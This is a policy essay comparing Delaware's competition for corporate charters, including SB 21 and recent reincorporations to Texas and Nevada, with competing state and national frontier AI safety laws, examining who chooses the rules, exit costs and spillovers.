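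The tracker has the same selection problem as the older event studies, since it can't include boards that considered a move but dropped the idea. Shareholders rejected only one of the proposals, at Texas Capital Bancshares, whose shares had fallen when it announced the plan. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the vote stopping moves that investors dislike.

### What a null result can rule out

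Null results are most useful as evidence against large effects. The tracker's average and spread imply a 95% range of about −1.1% to +0.6%, so investors probably don't heavily punish or reward a typical move to Texas or Nevada. Rhee's and Subramanian's results also make a 5% Delaware premium hard to believe for large companies. But the tracker could easily miss an average loss of 0.5%, which would cost the shareholders of a $5 billion company $25 million.

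An average near zero may also combine gains and losses that cancel out, as it did in Heron and Lewellen's study. Someone who looked only at that average could have wrongly concluded that the change of law made no difference.

The immediate share price reaction to a law can also differ from its later effect on company value. Share prices fell when Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on its companies in 1990, but Daines, Li and Wang (2021) found that the law later raised Tobin's q. A null result from one of these tools therefore doesn't guarantee a null result from the other.

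A comparison between states also can't detect an effect that all of them share. Rhee accepts that basic rules such as limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, affect value. They create no premium because every state has them. A harmful rule would be just as hard to detect if every state adopted it. In the $100 million example, without Delaware's better courts and network benefits, companies in every state would be worth $97 million. Researchers would find no difference between states, even though shareholders everywhere had lost 3%.

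## What each side predicts for competing AI rules

Research on corporate charters has not settled what competition between states leads to, and writers on AI rules disagree just as widely. Some expect governments to undercut one another with weaker rules. Others expect the strict rules of one large market to become the standard everywhere, and still others expect states to try out different rules without much conflict. These views predict what governments and developers will do, so events could prove them wrong.

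### Governments will undercut one another

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe rule-making as a game between governments and technology companies. The simplest version has one government, which can't influence the rules anywhere else:

1. The government decides whether to regulate conduct within its borders. It may decide not to, because it sees little harm or expects the rule to cost too much to police.
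2. If it does regulate, each company complies, evades the rule or leaves the market. Evasion means moving an activity to a place with looser rules while still selling to customers in the stricter one.
3. If companies evade the rule, the government either tolerates this or extends the law to conduct abroad.

The game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or exit. Google Books is an example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allows a fair-use defence, and Europeans could still use the service. The United States extended its own law abroad in 2018. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to turn over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, and Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which lets investigators with a warrant or subpoena demand data from American companies wherever they keep it.

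AI developers might be able to do what Google did. The EU AI Act requires them to have a copyright policy, but it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to train their models outside Europe.

In the second version of the game, several governments compete, and companies can share what they gain by moving with the government that receives them. In a hypothetical example, a developer saves $100 million a year by moving to a permissive country and pays out $30 million of that in local taxes and higher wages. The weaker rules cause $150 million of harm in other countries. The developer gains $70 million and the host country gains $30 million, but the world loses $50 million overall. The harm is a spillover, a cost or benefit of a rule that falls outside the jurisdiction that made it.

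Lancieri and colleagues' real-world example is Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation. As more companies came, hired local people at high salaries and increased exports, Ireland had more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives. In a shorter account for ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues add that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of EU privacy law.

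The Irish case resembles charter competition in that a company can influence who supervises it. EU privacy law gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where the company has its main European establishment. Developers of general-purpose AI models can't influence this under the AI Act, because the European Commission enforces the rules for those models itself. They may have more choice among regulatory sandboxes, the national programmes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit differences between these programmes, so that some attract far more interest than others.

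Several other writers share the worry. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a regulatory race to the bottom if nobody coordinates international, national and industry rules. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), Chinmayi Arun argues that the major AI companies experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules. Lancieri and colleagues also treat a race to the bottom as a risk, but they think fragmentation is the most likely outcome, with governments insisting on their own rules and cooperating occasionally.

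### Weaker rules for the sake of speed

Governments may also weaken their rules without trying to attract anyone. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a belief, common in Washington and present in a narrower form in Beijing, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

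- A period of faster development produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Getting ahead adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly supervised deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing the shrinking lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later.

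The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri points out that Britain's sandbox for financial firms cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and that American drug reviews became much faster after Congress reformed them in 1992. But both comparisons are with older or slower regulation, so they show that good regulation can be quicker than bad regulation, not that it causes no delay. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

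On the third, Abiri argues that racing spreads dangerous capabilities to rivals within months and removes the safeguards against their misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A government could reply that even a few months' lead might matter in a crisis, for example if it let the country's defenders repair software before an enemy could attack it.

If Abiri is right that good rules cost developers little, developers gain little by moving and governments gain little by undercutting one another. Abiri still expects deregulation to continue, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like a simple story about a race. On this view, governments could end up with weak rules even if no developer threatened to leave.

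If American states were undercutting one another, we would expect each new law to be weaker than the last, or states to loosen existing laws as developers left. This has not happened among the three states with frontier laws. Illinois acted last and added its yearly audit. New York did retreat somewhat. Its 2025 bill would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, but the governor had it rewritten to resemble California's law.

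The prediction fits national governments better. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a possible invitation for companies to move their operations to the United States. A 2024 expert report for the European Commission's president criticised the AI Act as too complex and called for its reform, citing global competition in AI.

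### One large market will set the rules for everyone

The opposite prediction is that strict rules will spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that operates under many sets of rules complies with the strictest set, then lobbies other governments to adopt it. The company has already paid to comply, so it benefits if its competitors must pay too.

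For example, when the EU required phones sold there to use USB-C, Apple changed its new iPhones everywhere, though it could have kept the old connector in other markets. Strict rules can also spread because legislatures copy them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that privacy laws in Asia and the Americas have borrowed from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

In Lancieri and colleagues' account, the Brussels effect depends on several conditions:

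- The market is large, so companies don't want to give it up.
- Its government has the staff and expertise to enforce strict rules.
- The regulated activity can't easily move out of the rules' reach.
- Making separate versions of the product for different markets costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere.
- No other important government insists on a rule that conflicts with it.

The California effect, which some critics call the Sacramento effect, is the same process within the United States. The classic case is car emissions, which California limited in the early 1960s. But manufacturers could make separate versions of their cars more easily than the effect's name suggests. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how manufacturers adapted to two standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country. They asked for national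 rules only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own.

Making a separate AI model for each state may be harder. Kevin Frazier (2025), in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, argued that a developer can't afford 50 training runs, each of which may take months. If one state's law changes how a company trains a model, everyone in the country gets the changed model, including people who can't vote in that state. Frazier wants Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models and the states to govern how people use them.

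Testifying at the same hearing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer (2025) objected that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Thierer argues that states can't act as laboratories if one or two large ones set a minimum for everyone, because the other states then can't try lighter regulation. President Trump made a similar prediction in July 2025, saying that under 50 sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*).

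The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is more worried about small developers. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) sets out the firm's case by comparing AI developers with pork producers. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, noting that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line for California or stop selling there. A start-up that publishes an open model can't easily do any of these. Even if its licence forbids use in New York, someone else can download the model and offer it there.

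Competition between AI rules is very different from charter competition. Andreessen Horowitz could leave Delaware's corporate law by reincorporating in Nevada, but a New York AI law applies to models used by customers in New York, wherever the developer is incorporated.

These objections are stronger against the laws critics feared than against the three frontier-model laws that states have passed. All three apply only to the largest models and put their heaviest duties on large companies, so they affect few start-ups. A company can also publish documents, report incidents and hire an auditor without training a different model for each state. Frazier's argument would matter much more if a state dictated what a model may learn or set a limit on its risk.

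Others hope the strict market's rules will spread. Lancieri and colleagues describe the EU as trying to export the AI Act through voluntary adoption by companies. Some supporters of AI safety legislation look to California for the same reason. They see it as an advantage that a California law could protect people in Texas, at least while Congress does nothing. Large developers might also accept strict rules they can afford to follow if those rules keep smaller rivals out. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

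The clearest evidence against this prediction would be companies selling different products in different markets, or withholding products from the market with strict rules. Apple and Meta have held back AI models from Europe, citing uncertainty about its regulation. This is one reason Lancieri and colleagues doubt that there will be a Brussels effect for AI. They also think governments care too much about controlling the technology to let another country's rules prevail. Disclosure rules are a partial exception, because once a developer publishes its safety framework for California, people everywhere can read it, even if no other government asks for one.

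### States will experiment without much conflict

The case for letting states set different rules predates AI. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Wu (2025) opens *Techno-Federalism* with that passage. Fu and Phillips-Robins apply the idea to AI and find it partly convincing. States already regulate schools, policing and insurance, so they know the local conditions in which people use AI. If one state's rule fails, other states can avoid adopting it. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, and their laws may push Congress to act.

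The arguments against a patchwork are mostly about scale. Developers sell nearly the same model nationwide, and each extra set of definitions and forms adds costs without bringing in new customers. A state legislature also has little reason to consider the burdens it imposes on people elsewhere. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Wu is also concerned that technology companies use differences between jurisdictions to pressure regulators.

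In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found no sign of the feared chaos in state AI laws. States had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images, or only set up study groups. Only Colorado had passed a broad law that placed heavy duties on developers. Bills aimed at the most advanced models mostly required transparency. They concluded that no single state was close to setting national policy across all of AI, and that the case for federal rules was strongest in model development.

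California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws since then, and the finding about chaos still holds. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can meet all three by meeting the shortest. Governor Hochul complained in September 2025 about states having different rules, and she later brought New York's law close to California's.

The Illinois audit only partly fits the finding about transparency, because it checks what a company does and not just what it discloses. These states have not used Colorado's broad law as a model, and Colorado was reconsidering its approach. Center Forward (2026) lists an announcement that a state working group had unanimously backed a revised framework.

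The statement that no state was about to set national policy has held up least well. No single outlier state has done so, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states together have set a de facto standard for developers of advanced models. This shared standard is closer to the California effect than to 50 separate experiments.

The similarity that prevents conflict also limits what anyone can learn. A researcher would want to compare developers that have audits with those that don't to find out whether audits reduce accidents. But large developers that sell across the country will all come under the Illinois law, and people in Ohio will use the same audited models as people in Chicago. The states can still learn whether audits are affordable and whether auditors find anything, but it will be hard to measure the effect on safety by comparing one state with another.

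This prediction would fail if a developer could not obey one state's law without breaking another's, or if companies began withholding models from particular states. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress could respond quickly with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Less than a month after Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule. Vermont's case was unusual, though, because experts broadly agreed that the food was safe and about half the other states were considering similar labels.

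### How much of this rests on Delaware?

These predictions draw little on research about corporate charters. Lancieri and colleagues draw on copyright, antitrust and Irish tax policy, while Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on cars, food and aviation. Neither work discusses Delaware's competition for charters. Frazier mentions Delaware only to argue that a large state like Virginia had no more authority over national matters in the founding era than a small one like Delaware.

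An article in The National Law Review on a proposed ban on state AI laws quotes James Madison's complaint to Thomas Jefferson that states were undermining one another's trade policies. When Massachusetts retaliated against British restrictions, Connecticut opened its ports, and Delaware later did something similar to a neighbour. This example fits the fear of undercutting better than corporate charters do, because a free port draws trade away from a neighbour and makes its policy less effective. It is still an imperfect guide to the frontier AI laws, since a ship could avoid Massachusetts by landing in Connecticut, but a developer can't avoid one state's law by going to another state.

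People use the phrase "race to the bottom" more widely than the evidence supports. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a *Harvard Law Review* article on the internal affairs doctrine, reports that many people believe the doctrine caused such a race among states. That belief is indeed common, but the share-price studies don't establish it, and Kahan and Kamar doubted that most states were competing at all. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* predicts a race to the bottom if states regulate AI, while Thierer predicts that the strictest states will prevail. Both use their prediction to argue against leaving AI to the states, although it is unlikely that both are right about the same rules.

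### The conditions that divide the predictions

A government might undercut its neighbours on one kind of rule and follow the strictest market on another, depending on five conditions. Charter competition is at one extreme on the first two, because a company chooses which corporate law governs it and can switch to another without moving its business.

| Condition | Governments undercut one another if | One strict market sets the rules if | States experiment with little conflict if |
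|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Developers can pick the government that regulates them | The rules apply to anyone who sells in the market | Each state chooses rules for activity within its borders |
| Exit costs | Developers can move cheaply and keep their customers | Giving up the market costs more than complying | Adapting to each state costs little, so nobody needs to leave |
| Spillovers | Most of the harm from weak rules falls on outsiders | The strict rule changes what outsiders receive | Most costs and benefits stay in the state |
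| Government incentives | Taxes, jobs or a strategic lead outweigh the harm to the government's own people | Protecting residents matters more than keeping every developer | Officials want to learn and will copy what works |
| Central authority | No higher government sets a minimum | No higher government overrides the strict rule | A higher government steps in only when rules truly conflict |

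## Who chooses the rules, and whose losses count

Who chooses the law matters a great deal, even within charter competition. Kahan points out that companies choose their corporate law in several settings, and that we have no reason to expect the same result in each. Different people have power over the decision in each setting, and they stand to gain different things from it.

### Founders, hired managers and controlling shareholders

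Before a company goes public, its owners choose where to incorporate it, and they have a reason to choose well because the choice affects the price of the shares they will sell. Afterwards, hired managers need a shareholder vote to reincorporate it elsewhere. They don't need one to stay, which Kahan also counts as a choice, so managers who like the current law can keep choosing it for decades.

Some hired managers don't want protective law. A chief executive who will retire next year gains little from a rule against hostile takeovers, because it would mostly protect a successor, but may gain a lot from a higher share price. Managers also dominate their boards less than they did 40 years ago, because outside directors have become more numerous and more powerful.

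A controlling shareholder has more power over where to incorporate and can profit from lax law for longer. If the law lets controlling shareholders take more from the company, a buyer should pay more for the controlling stake, so the seller also profits from what later owners can take. Controlling shareholders also want different rules. They hardly need takeover defences but gain from rules that make it hard to sue over self-dealing. This may be why Nevada and Texas have worked so hard to limit lawsuits.

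Kahan and Rock (2025), in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, worry most about controllers who have many votes and few shares, usually through dual-class stock. Jeff Green, who founded the advertising technology company Trade Desk, had 48.5% of its votes but only 9.3% of its equity, whereas Bill Gates owned 45% of Microsoft. Suppose a deal would cost a company $100 million and bring its controller $40 million. A controller with 45% of the equity would lose $45 million on the shares and so would reject the deal, but one with 9.3% would lose only $9.3 million and come out $30.7 million ahead.

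Dual-class companies made up about 9% of American companies going public from 1995 to 1999 and 27% from 2020 to 2024. Among technology companies, the share rose from 5.5% to 44%.

### How shareholders voted on recent moves

The votes on recent reincorporations, which Analysis Group has collected, look very different depending on whether anyone controls the company.

| Company | Move | Largest voting stake | Votes in favour |
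|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | Delaware to Texas, June 2026 | Michael Dell, 78% | 94% or 97% |
| Dream Finders Homes | Delaware to Texas, June 2026 | Patrick Zalupski, 84% | 86% |
| Samsara | Delaware to Nevada, May 2026 | Sanjit Biswas and John Bicket, 77% together | Written consent |
| Coinbase | Delaware to Texas, December 2025 | Brian Armstrong, 49% | Written consent |
| Datadog | Delaware to Nevada, April 2026 | Olivier Pomel and Alexis Lê-Quôc, 30% together | 57% |
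| FirstCash | Delaware to Texas, June 2026 | BlackRock, 11% | 54% |
| ExxonMobil | New Jersey to Texas, July 2026 | Vanguard, 9% | 71% |

Michael Dell alone had enough votes to move Dell's legal home from Delaware to Texas. *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) reported 97% approval, while Analysis Group gives 94% in one table and 97% in another. Because Dell controlled the outcome, we can infer little from either figure about what the other shareholders wanted. Their views are clearer at Dream Finders Homes, where Zalupski had 84% of the votes and the move received 86%, so few of the other votes can have supported it.

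Six of the twelve large companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026 had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Two of those six moved by written consent, and the other four won between 70% and 94% of the vote. The six companies without such a shareholder won more narrowly, with between 50% and 63%.

Written consent lets shareholders with enough votes approve a move by signing a document, without a meeting. Dropbox left Delaware this way, and Kahan and Rock write that its other shareholders did not have even "the illusion of influence". Tripadvisor held a vote, and the move passed without a majority of the other votes because Greg Maffei, who controlled the company, voted for it.

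Moving Trade Desk to Nevada would allow Green alone to extend the company's dual-class structure, which was due to expire. Extending it in Delaware would probably have required either the consent of the other shareholders and independent directors or proof that the extension was fair. Delaware courts generally don't apply their strict fairness test to a controlled company's decision to leave, so Green could avoid the test by moving the company before extending the structure.

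ExxonMobil had no controlling shareholder, and its board promised shareholders that it would not adopt any optional Texas provisions that weakened their rights compared with New Jersey law. Those provisions include minimum stakes for suing directors and for putting proposals to a vote. A controlling shareholder would have had less need to make such a promise. SMU's *Read the Fine Print*, an essay defending the move, argues that the promise refutes critics such as Christina Sautter, who called the move "corporate disenfranchisement by design". The essay adds that New Jersey law already allowed limits on proposals and could make small shareholders post a bond before they sued.

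The critics reply that a future board could adopt the Texas limits by changing the bylaws. The essay answers that boards everywhere can change bylaws, which is true, but the states differ in what a changed bylaw can do. A federal court in Texas has dismissed a suit against Southwest Airlines' directors because of the company's 3% minimum stake. In Delaware, it is unsettled whether a company may set such a minimum. ExxonMobil's shareholders have a public promise and can replace directors who break it, which gives them some protection, but less than a legal bar would.

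Archer Aviation's proposal to move from Delaware to Texas failed on June 26, 2026, with 30.82% in favour. Analysis Group calculates this percentage using each company's own voting rule. If Archer's rule counted all shares entitled to vote, not voting had the same effect as voting no, so the result may reflect indifference as much as opposition. Even so, Archer's board needed active support from its shareholders to move the company, whereas Michael Dell did not need the support of any other shareholder.

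### What Delaware gave controlling shareholders

Delaware responded to the threat of departures with SB 21, which changed the rules for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. If a controlling shareholder sold the company a building, for example, Delaware courts would normally make the shareholder prove that both the price and the negotiations were fair. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about Match Group, that a controlling shareholder could avoid this test only by getting both the approval of a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes.

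SB 21 made four main changes:

- Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders and taking the company private.
- A shareholder without a majority counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the business.
- The law presumes that directors are independent if they meet the stock exchange's standards, even if the controller chose them. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.
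- Shareholders have a narrower right to inspect company records, which they often need as evidence before they can sue.

The one-third minimum would have excluded Elon Musk at Tesla. Some professors argue that courts may still identify other controllers under the older, case-by-case test, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025).

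In *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, Pacces (2026) expects controllers to rely on the committee rather than a shareholder vote, which costs more and which they might lose. If so, the other shareholders have in practice lost their vote on most of these deals.

According to Kahan and Rock, Meta had announced that it was considering leaving Delaware. Governor Matt Meyer met with Meta and several Silicon Valley firms, then asked lawyers from two Delaware law firms to draft the law in secret. A small group finished the bill in two weeks, bypassing the state bar's Corporation Law Council, which normally drafts such changes. Legislators introduced the bill on February 17, 2025. The Senate passed it on March 13 and the House on March 25, and Meyer signed it the same day, 36 days after its introduction.

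Delaware had usually been slower. It took 17 months to limit directors' liability after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. In 1988, when the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton told clients that it might be time to leave Delaware because a judge had restricted poison pills, the legislature did nothing, and the Delaware Supreme Court later settled the question. Kahan and Rock explain the difference partly by who was threatening to leave. Lipton's clients had widely spread ownership, and many of their shareholders wanted to accept takeover bids, so the managers might have lost a vote on leaving. A controlling shareholder can move a company with little or no outside support.

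They also blame changes among Delaware's lawyers. More firms now compete for the work, and many local lawyers belong to national firms that can earn fees wherever a client is incorporated. Lawyers who draft the state's statutes therefore find it harder to refuse what their clients want. In *Should Corporate Law Go Private?* (2025), Lund and Talley likewise use the 2025 amendments as a case study of interest-group politics.

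Supporters call SB 21 a correction to courts that had become too suspicious of controllers. Musk's pay is their best example, because shareholders other than Musk had approved the package twice but a lower court cancelled it. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that Musk had breached a duty but let the pay stand and awarded damages of $1. Pacces takes the middle view that SB 21 makes it easier for controllers to get deals approved but still lets courts step in if an approval was a sham.

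The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on February 27, 2026. A shareholder of Clearway Energy had claimed that the company overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset. Disinterested directors had approved the purchase, but the other shareholders had not voted on it, so SB 21 might protect a deal that the Match ruling would have exposed to the fairness test. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* sets out the shareholder's two objections:

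- The law took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant fair remedies. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and the legislature may change the rules it applies.
- Applying the law to earlier deals violated due process. The Supreme Court held that the shareholder could still challenge the purchase, though only under the new rules.

The law covers past deals unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). As with Nevada's 2017 law, people who had bought shares under one set of rules became subject to another without voting for the change.

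### Did SB 21 cost shareholders money?

In *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita (2025) compared share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. Their event date was February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies lost about 1.4% relative to the others, after adjustments for size, profitability, debt and other features.

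The losses were larger where controllers had more power. Delaware companies in which one block had more than 15% of the votes did about 1.6 percentage points worse than other Delaware companies. Dual-class companies did about 2.4 points worse than single-class ones. Actively managed funds also reduced their holdings in Delaware companies relative to index funds. Investors had hardly reacted to the Match ruling, so they don't seem to have thought the old rules were costing them much.

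One weakness is that the news reached all 1,000 Delaware companies at once, so the effects of unrelated news that day might not average out. News about technology companies, for example, could move the share prices of many Delaware companies together, and those of dual-class companies most of all. Khoo and Tallarita got similar results with several methods of adjusting for risk, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

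Pacces adds that some of the losses later reversed, after amendments from the state bar association made clear that courts would still have a role. Investors may have disliked the uncertainty as well as the weaker protection. Pacces notes that new incorporations in Delaware rose substantially in 2025, but this is weak evidence about public shareholders because most new companies are private and, as Pacces concedes, founders may have had no state friendlier to investors.

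A second study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, found no discernible effect. Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, with the others in the index. Average returns did not differ, and dual-class companies did no worse than the rest.

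This result can be reconciled with the first. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff measured returns from the bill's introduction to its signing, about 27 trading days. Ordinary news moves share prices roughly three times as much over 27 days as over three, so an effect of 1.4% is much harder to detect. A loss in February that reversed in March would also disappear from the total. However, they also checked the main dates separately and found that Delaware companies did worse on some and better on others, with no significant difference overall.

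Their sample was also poorly suited to finding harm at controlled companies. Kahan and Rock counted only 36 companies in the S&P 500 that had more than one class of shares in March 2025. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff adjusted for the overall market but not for size or industry, and they acknowledge that the largest companies may be less exposed to abuse by insiders. Khoo and Tallarita's study is better designed to detect an effect. It gives good reason to think that investors in controlled companies at first expected to lose from SB 21, but it is less clear how much of the loss lasted.

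Khoo and Tallarita's estimate that the fall cost shareholders roughly $700 billion is harder to accept. That sum is 1.4% of $50 trillion, so they seem to have multiplied the average fall by the companies' combined value. But an average usually counts each company once, however large it is. In a hypothetical market, nine companies are worth $10 billion each and fall by 1.5%, while a tenth is worth $910 billion and falls by 0.5%:

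average fall = (9 × 1.5% + 0.5%) ÷ 10 = 1.4%

actual loss = 1.5% of $90 billion + 0.5% of $910 billion = $5.9 billion

Multiplying the average by the total value of $1 trillion would give a loss of $14 billion, more than twice the true figure. The S&P 500 study gives some reason to suspect that the largest companies fell by less. The 1.4% is also a difference between Delaware companies and others. If Delaware companies fell by 0.9% and the others rose by 0.5%, the difference would be 1.4%, but Delaware shareholders would have lost only 0.9%.

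### Who chooses in AI

An AI developer decides where to train a model, whether to release it and where to sell it. Many of the people the model might harm have no part in those decisions. If a criminal used a model to help make a poison, the victims might never have used the model or heard of the company that built it. They would have no shares to sell and no vote at the company's annual meeting. No share price reflects their risk in advance, so a researcher could not measure the harm to them from a weaker safety law as Khoo and Tallarita measured SB 21's cost to investors.

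The people at risk do vote for governments. The frontier AI laws mostly apply to whoever sells or deploys in a place, so Illinois voters can have some influence over a developer based in Texas. Trade Desk's outside shareholders had no such protection once Green decided to move to Nevada. But a legislature acts slowly and knows less about a new model than its developer does, and many of the people at risk live in places without such a law.

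A developer's corporate charter does not set its safety duties. The Texas charter of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Texas corporate law settle its investors' rights, but not how it must test a model or whom it must tell about an accident. Shareholders could in principle sue directors who knowingly let a company break a safety law, but Texas allows a company to require that those who sue hold up to 3% of its shares. If SpaceX set the requirement at 3%, they would need shares worth about $53 billion at its valuation when it went public. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the people it had injured.

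A founder could write a safety commitment into the charter, as some founders do with takeover defences. But shareholders would normally be the ones to enforce it, and they could agree with the board to remove it.

Other people have some influence over developers, and may protect the public while protecting themselves. Business customers are probably the most effective, because they can compare products, demand tests and switch suppliers. But they push hardest on the failures they would suffer themselves. A bank won't buy a model that leaks account details, and its complaints may lead to a safer product for everyone. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons, since it would bear hardly any of the harm.

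Liability can give a developer a reason to protect strangers, if a court would hold it responsible and it could afford to pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $200 million on a safeguard that prevents a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, five times its cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it would save money by skipping the safeguard. A richer developer would have more to lose, but its victims would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. Fines under the state laws add little. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold.

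An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. This could work well for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers can estimate their cost from past claims. Insurers have no such record for the disasters that the frontier laws describe, and they can limit how much they will pay for them or exclude them altogether. They also have no reason to charge for harm that the developer can't be made to pay for. Insurance therefore passes on the incentives that liability creates and can strengthen them, but it can't do much where liability is weak.

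Employees often learn about a danger before anyone outside the company, and a developer that relies on scarce experts can't easily ignore them. California's law protects safety staff who report serious risks. Unlike customers, employees may object to a harm that would never affect them. But many hold shares and would lose money if a release were late. When the most worried employees resign, they leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less. Employees would also have less influence if developers needed fewer of them.

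Investors care about an accident mainly if it would cost them money. A fund that owns shares across the economy has a wider interest than a founder does, since a major cyberattack could damage hundreds of the other companies it invests in. Such funds can sometimes change a company's direction. In 2021 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street helped Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned 0.02% of ExxonMobil and was pressing it on sustainability, replace three of the company's twelve directors. ExxonMobil's managers opposed the campaign, but they did not control the vote. If an AI developer's founder held most of the votes, the same investors could not replace any director without the founder's consent.

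## What it costs to leave a jurisdiction

Whoever can choose a company's law still has to decide whether a change is worthwhile. A company usually gives up little by changing the corporate law that governs it, because it keeps its customers, staff and property. A developer that wants to escape an AI safety law usually has to give up more.

### What a company pays to change its charter

*The Dexit Continues* (Cox, 2025) puts the Texas filing fee at $300 and calls the process of moving relatively straightforward, though a company may need its lenders' consent. *Delaware's Corporate Advantages May Outweigh Benefits of Relocation* (Goodwin, 2025) warns of less obvious drawbacks, including long legal reviews and possible trouble raising money later.

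A small company can save money by leaving. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals told shareholders that it paid $200,000 a year in Delaware franchise tax and would pay $650 in Nevada, according to Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America*. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative puts Sonoma's market value at about $6 million, so the saving would be more than 3% of that each year. A company worth $50 billion would not move to save the same amount.

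The shareholder vote is a bigger obstacle when nobody controls the company. *Choosing Your Corporate Home* (Santistevan, Mencher and Dunshee) reports that the firms that advise shareholders have generally opposed moves to Nevada and Texas, and that large institutions often have too. Texas Capital Bancshares lost its vote in April 2026, with 18.2 million shares in favour and 22.0 million against, according to SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Legal & litigation risk* (2026). It needed a majority of all outstanding shares, not just of those voted. Coinbase's two founders, who held about 78% of the votes, approved its move by signing a consent on November 4, 2025, and the company was under Texas law six weeks later.

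A company that leaves Delaware also gives up the state's network benefits and expert courts, though it can keep a small part of them by contract. Santistevan and colleagues note that some companies chartered elsewhere choose Delaware law for their merger agreements. These companies can't choose Delaware law for their directors' duties, because the law of the state that chartered them governs those duties.

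Shareholders may sue over the move, claiming that the company described the legal changes inaccurately or that insiders arranged the move for their own benefit. In some forms of merger, shareholders can also ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them out in cash.

### How often companies move

Public companies rarely change their state of incorporation. Kahan cites two counts, of 373 and 607 moves, and both average a little over thirty a year. That is about one in 200 of the public companies in Bebchuk and Cohen's data each year.

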